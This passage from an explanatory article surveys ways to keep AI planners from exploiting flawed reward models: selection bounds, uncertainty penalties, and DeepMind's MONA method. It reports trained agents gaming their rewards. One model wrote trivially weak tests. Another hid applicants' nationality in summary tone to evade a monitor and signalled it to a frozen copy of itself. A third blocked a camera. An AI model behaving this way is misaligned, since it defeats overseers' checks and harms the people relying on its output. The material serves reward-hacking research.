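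This protection depends on the base distribution. If a tenth of the base plans are disastrous but score well, the top 1% may all be disastrous. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that both the distribution and the cut-off are hard to choose, and Turner raised the same doubt.

Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that shows what a planner gains by spreading its choice:

true gain ≥ estimated gain − σ × s

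- Both gains are relative to picking a candidate at random.
- σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors over the candidates.
- s measures how far the planner's choice departs from a random pick. If it chooses at random among the best k of N candidates, s is √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the scores of 256 candidates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The top candidate has an estimated gain of about 2.8, but s is 16, so its true gain could be as low as −5.2. A random choice from the top 64 has an estimated gain of 1.3, but s is 1.7, so its true gain is at least 0.4. These bounds allow for the worst possible pattern of errors. If the errors were independent of the true values and followed a bell curve, the top candidate would be the better choice.

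A planner has to know σ to use the bound. Bakshi and Bose estimate it by having a judge rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and checking how often the reward model agrees. When the pairs were ranked by their true returns, the planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate, although its returns were 6% to 14% lower than the cloned policy's without search. With the reward model trained on human labels, it did not search at all. A real robot would need a person as the judge, and a person can't detect mistakes they share with the reward model. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training clips ranked the pairs, but in all 10 when the other researcher did.

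Khattar and colleagues tried a softer selection rule, under which better-scoring movements are more likely but not certain to be chosen. With a simulator that made the robot's arm respond too weakly, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. Strict selection with an accurate simulator reached only 49.8%, so the softer rule may also have compensated for flaws in the scoring formula, or part of the difference may be chance.

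### Pessimism under uncertainty

Spreading the choice treats all high scores as equally suspect. A pessimistic planner instead lowers a plan's score more when the evaluator is more uncertain about it. One version uses several reward models and penalizes disagreement between them, as some planners do with ensembles of world models. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, this raised the return of hard search on the drawer from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels. It made little difference with human labels, where the return rose from 216 to 261, or on the plate, where it fell from 436 to 406. In those cases, the reward models may have made the same mistakes.

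Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty with a single reward model. They train a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so it loses points:

adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

They trained the second network only on the school maths problems and then tested it on harder maths and on a varied set of reasoning tasks as well. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

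| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on the school problems. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, which means much of the improvement there came from relying less on a poor evaluator.

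Pessimism can make the agent reject the best plan when that plan is unusual. The penalty is also an evaluator with its own errors, so a wide enough search may find bad plans that look typical and escape the penalty.

Collecting new labels on the planner's own behaviour addresses the errors directly. When Bakshi and Bose used half of 500 synthetic labels on clips of this behaviour, the return of hard search on the drawer rose from 504 to 834. Adding the ensemble penalty raised it to 975. This was the only combination that beat the cloned policy's 898 on the drawer with 500 labels.

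### Approval one step at a time

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of searching for a long plan that leads to the best outcome. There are far fewer single actions than plans, so there are fewer ways to fool the overseer. Turner doubted that this is enough if one action can be three paragraphs of text.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA trains the agent to maximize only

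r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

- r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s.
- r_A is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on.

The second term serves the same purpose as the value function at the end of a short rollout. But a value function is trained on what happened after similar actions, including any successful cheating, while the approval comes from someone's prediction and must not depend on the actual outcome. If an agent finds a plan whose early steps make no sense to the overseer, those steps get no approval, even if the plan would bring a high reward. This works even if the overseer would never have recognized the plan as cheating.

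MONA is a way to train policies, so its results are indirect evidence about planners. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. The first reward checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
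- **Loan applications.** The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalizes any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and the same finances sceptically when the applicant was English. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
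- **Blocks and a camera.** On a small board, an agent should push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. An agent trained to look far ahead blocked the camera with one of the blocks and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block. With an approval signal that contained a lot of random noise, it needed to look more than one step ahead to do the task well.

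In the two language-model settings, both methods trained on the same rewards, so MONA's advantage came from not giving the first step credit for making the second step easier, rather than from better supervision.

MONA's drawback is that it can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. MONA would probably never have learned that move. Its loan decisions were also about as accurate as they could be without nationality, so they scored lower than those of the model that cheated by using it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and monitoring was still practical.

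How the approval is produced makes a large difference. One test with the loan applications replaced the overseer's judgment with the results of letting a frozen copy of the model decide. The model being trained then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. Paying forecasters to predict the reward could cause the same problem, since they might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score.

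MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer, and an agent that needs approval has an incentive to make its action look better than it is. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a strong constraint for systems far more capable than people, and they don't know how small the steps would have to be.
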